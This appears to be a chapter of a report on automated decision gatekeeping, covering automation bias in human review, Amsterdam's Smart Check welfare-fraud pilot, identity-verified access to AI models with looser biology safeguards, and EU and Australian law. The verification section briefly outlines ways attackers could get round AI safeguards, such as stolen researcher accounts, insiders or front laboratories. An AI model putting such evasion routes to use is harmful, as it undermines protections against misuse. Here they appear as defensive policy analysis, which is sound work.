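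A right to appeal does little by itself to reassure people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of benefit recipients in which the prospect of an appeal raised trust in AI decisions only slightly.

### Human review

Reviewers often accept a machine's suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% with a correct suggestion to 46% with a wrong one.

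But reviewers don't always defer to software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to an American child abuse hotline. A technical fault made their software display some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records.

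This suggests that review helps most when the reviewer has evidence the detector lacks. HMRC's staff had little such evidence once the payroll check was gone, and Michigan's staff used some of the same averaged wages as MiDAS.

An agency can also have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, and test their attention by mixing in cases with known answers. Attackers can still flood reviewers with cases until they stop reading carefully, or persuade them with a story that would not have affected a machine's output.

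### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare fraud detector that used many of these protections. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, follows the project from its design in 2019 to its end in 2023.

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check was supposed to replace the caseworker in deciding which applications to send to investigators. According to internal city documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports, the main goal was to investigate fewer people but reject a higher share of those investigated. The city expected to keep up to 125 people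 out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

The city trained the model on the results of 3,400 earlier investigations. It chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each characteristic affects the score. Smart Check used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly.

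The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to remove some variables but still opposed the project. In March 2022 it wrote that screening everyone was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, even if a detector caught 90% of frauds and flagged 5% of honest applicants, 64% of the people it flagged would be honest. But Smart Check also looked for serious errors, and errors are more common than fraud.

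City officials defined fairness as wrongly investigating people from different groups at similar rates. In their first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

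The data scientists then retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases of non-Western applicants who had made significant errors and more weight to those of Western applicants who had done so. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal treatment of large groups could still hide bias against smaller ones, such as migrant women.

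The pilot ran from April to July 2023, according to the Dutch government's algorithm register. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a person also reviewed each one.

| | Tests before the pilot | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Finding applications worth investigating | 20% more accurate than caseworkers | No better than caseworkers |
| Number of people flagged | Expected to fall | Rose |
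| Groups wrongly flagged more often | Non-Dutch applicants and men at first, then no difference by nationality | Dutch nationals and women |

Lighthouse Reports also found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

The investigation doesn't establish why the results changed. They may have changed because the training data covered only people the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot scored ordinary applicants. Chance may also explain part of the reversal, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing mistakes between groups.

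In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later told the city council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

A project summary on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says instead that the pilot "yielded positive results" on the chosen measures and that it ended because of the council's concerns. The journalists' account is more convincing because they obtained the model and data and ran their own tests.

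The pilot protected applicants by exposing the model's faults before it replaced any caseworkers. But Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whom its own test had found biased, and has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. The pilot also provides little evidence about adaptive attackers, because nobody tested whether cheats could learn to pass. Publishing a model's characteristics could help them, although an address history in the city's records would be harder to fake than an answer on a form.

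### Verified access for professionals

Verification helps identify who is making a request, which the text alone can't do. Suppose a request about a virus is 100 times as common among attackers as among honest users. If one user in 1,000 is an attacker, the request has about a 9% chance of coming from one. If only one verified user in 100,000 is an attacker, that chance falls to 0.1% for verified users, so the filter can safely be more lenient with them.

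According to Anthropic, its Life Sciences Verification Program gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser safeguards on biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. Security teams apply through a separate Cyber Verification Program. By default, users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which may be a problem for a laboratory with confidential results.

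OpenAI's comparable scheme for biology, described in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and to have a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff and a named person who oversees access. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover claims against OpenAI that arise from unauthorised use.

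These conditions address the most obvious attacks on verification, which are stealing a researcher's account, recruiting an insider or setting up a fake laboratory. They would do less to stop a state weapons programme that uses a real research institute as a front. A verified account is also more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one, because it is subject to weaker filters.

The schemes favour people at established institutions. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers, but it offers the programme only to select institutions with service agreements. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* draws attention to poorly funded laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers whose intentions are mostly harmless but who work at the margins of normal safety rules. They are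 likely to struggle to meet OpenAI's requirements. But GovAI worries that they may cause accidents, which is some reason to be careful with them.

Even a simple identity check excludes some people. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that the check Anthropic uses for some Claude users takes about five minutes and requires a selfie and a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card. It does not accept photocopies, digital licences or student cards.

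Verification can make matters worse for honest people who remain unverified. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model about virology and 10 of them are attackers. If 9,000 honest researchers move to a verified programme, the share of attackers among unverified users rises from 0.1% to 1%. The chance that the suspicious request in the earlier example came from an attacker then rises from 9% to about 50%. A gatekeeper that minimises its expected losses would tighten the public filter, even though the number of attackers hasn't changed. The gatekeeper could avoid this by offering smaller laboratories and independent researchers another way to qualify, such as a recommendation from a verified scientist.

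### Legal duties in the EU and Australia

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

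An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off on a score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But Article 22 would not have helped many of the Dutch parents, because officials themselves decided to stop their payments.

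Human rights law can reach further. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts how a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020 because it violated the right to private and family life.

The EU's AI Act will add more specific duties. It treats AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so these systems will need human oversight, testing and records. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027. The Act also treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so some of the gatekeepers that face the most determined attackers will have fewer duties.

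Australia's new duty is narrower. From 10 December 2026, government agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, decisions that significantly affect people. They must also describe the kinds of information and decisions. The duty would have required the government to disclose that Robodebt was automated, but not to stop averaging incomes, which was already unlawful.

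The Royal Commission into Robodebt went further and recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services, with a clear way to seek review, plain explanations and published rules that independent experts could examine. In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.
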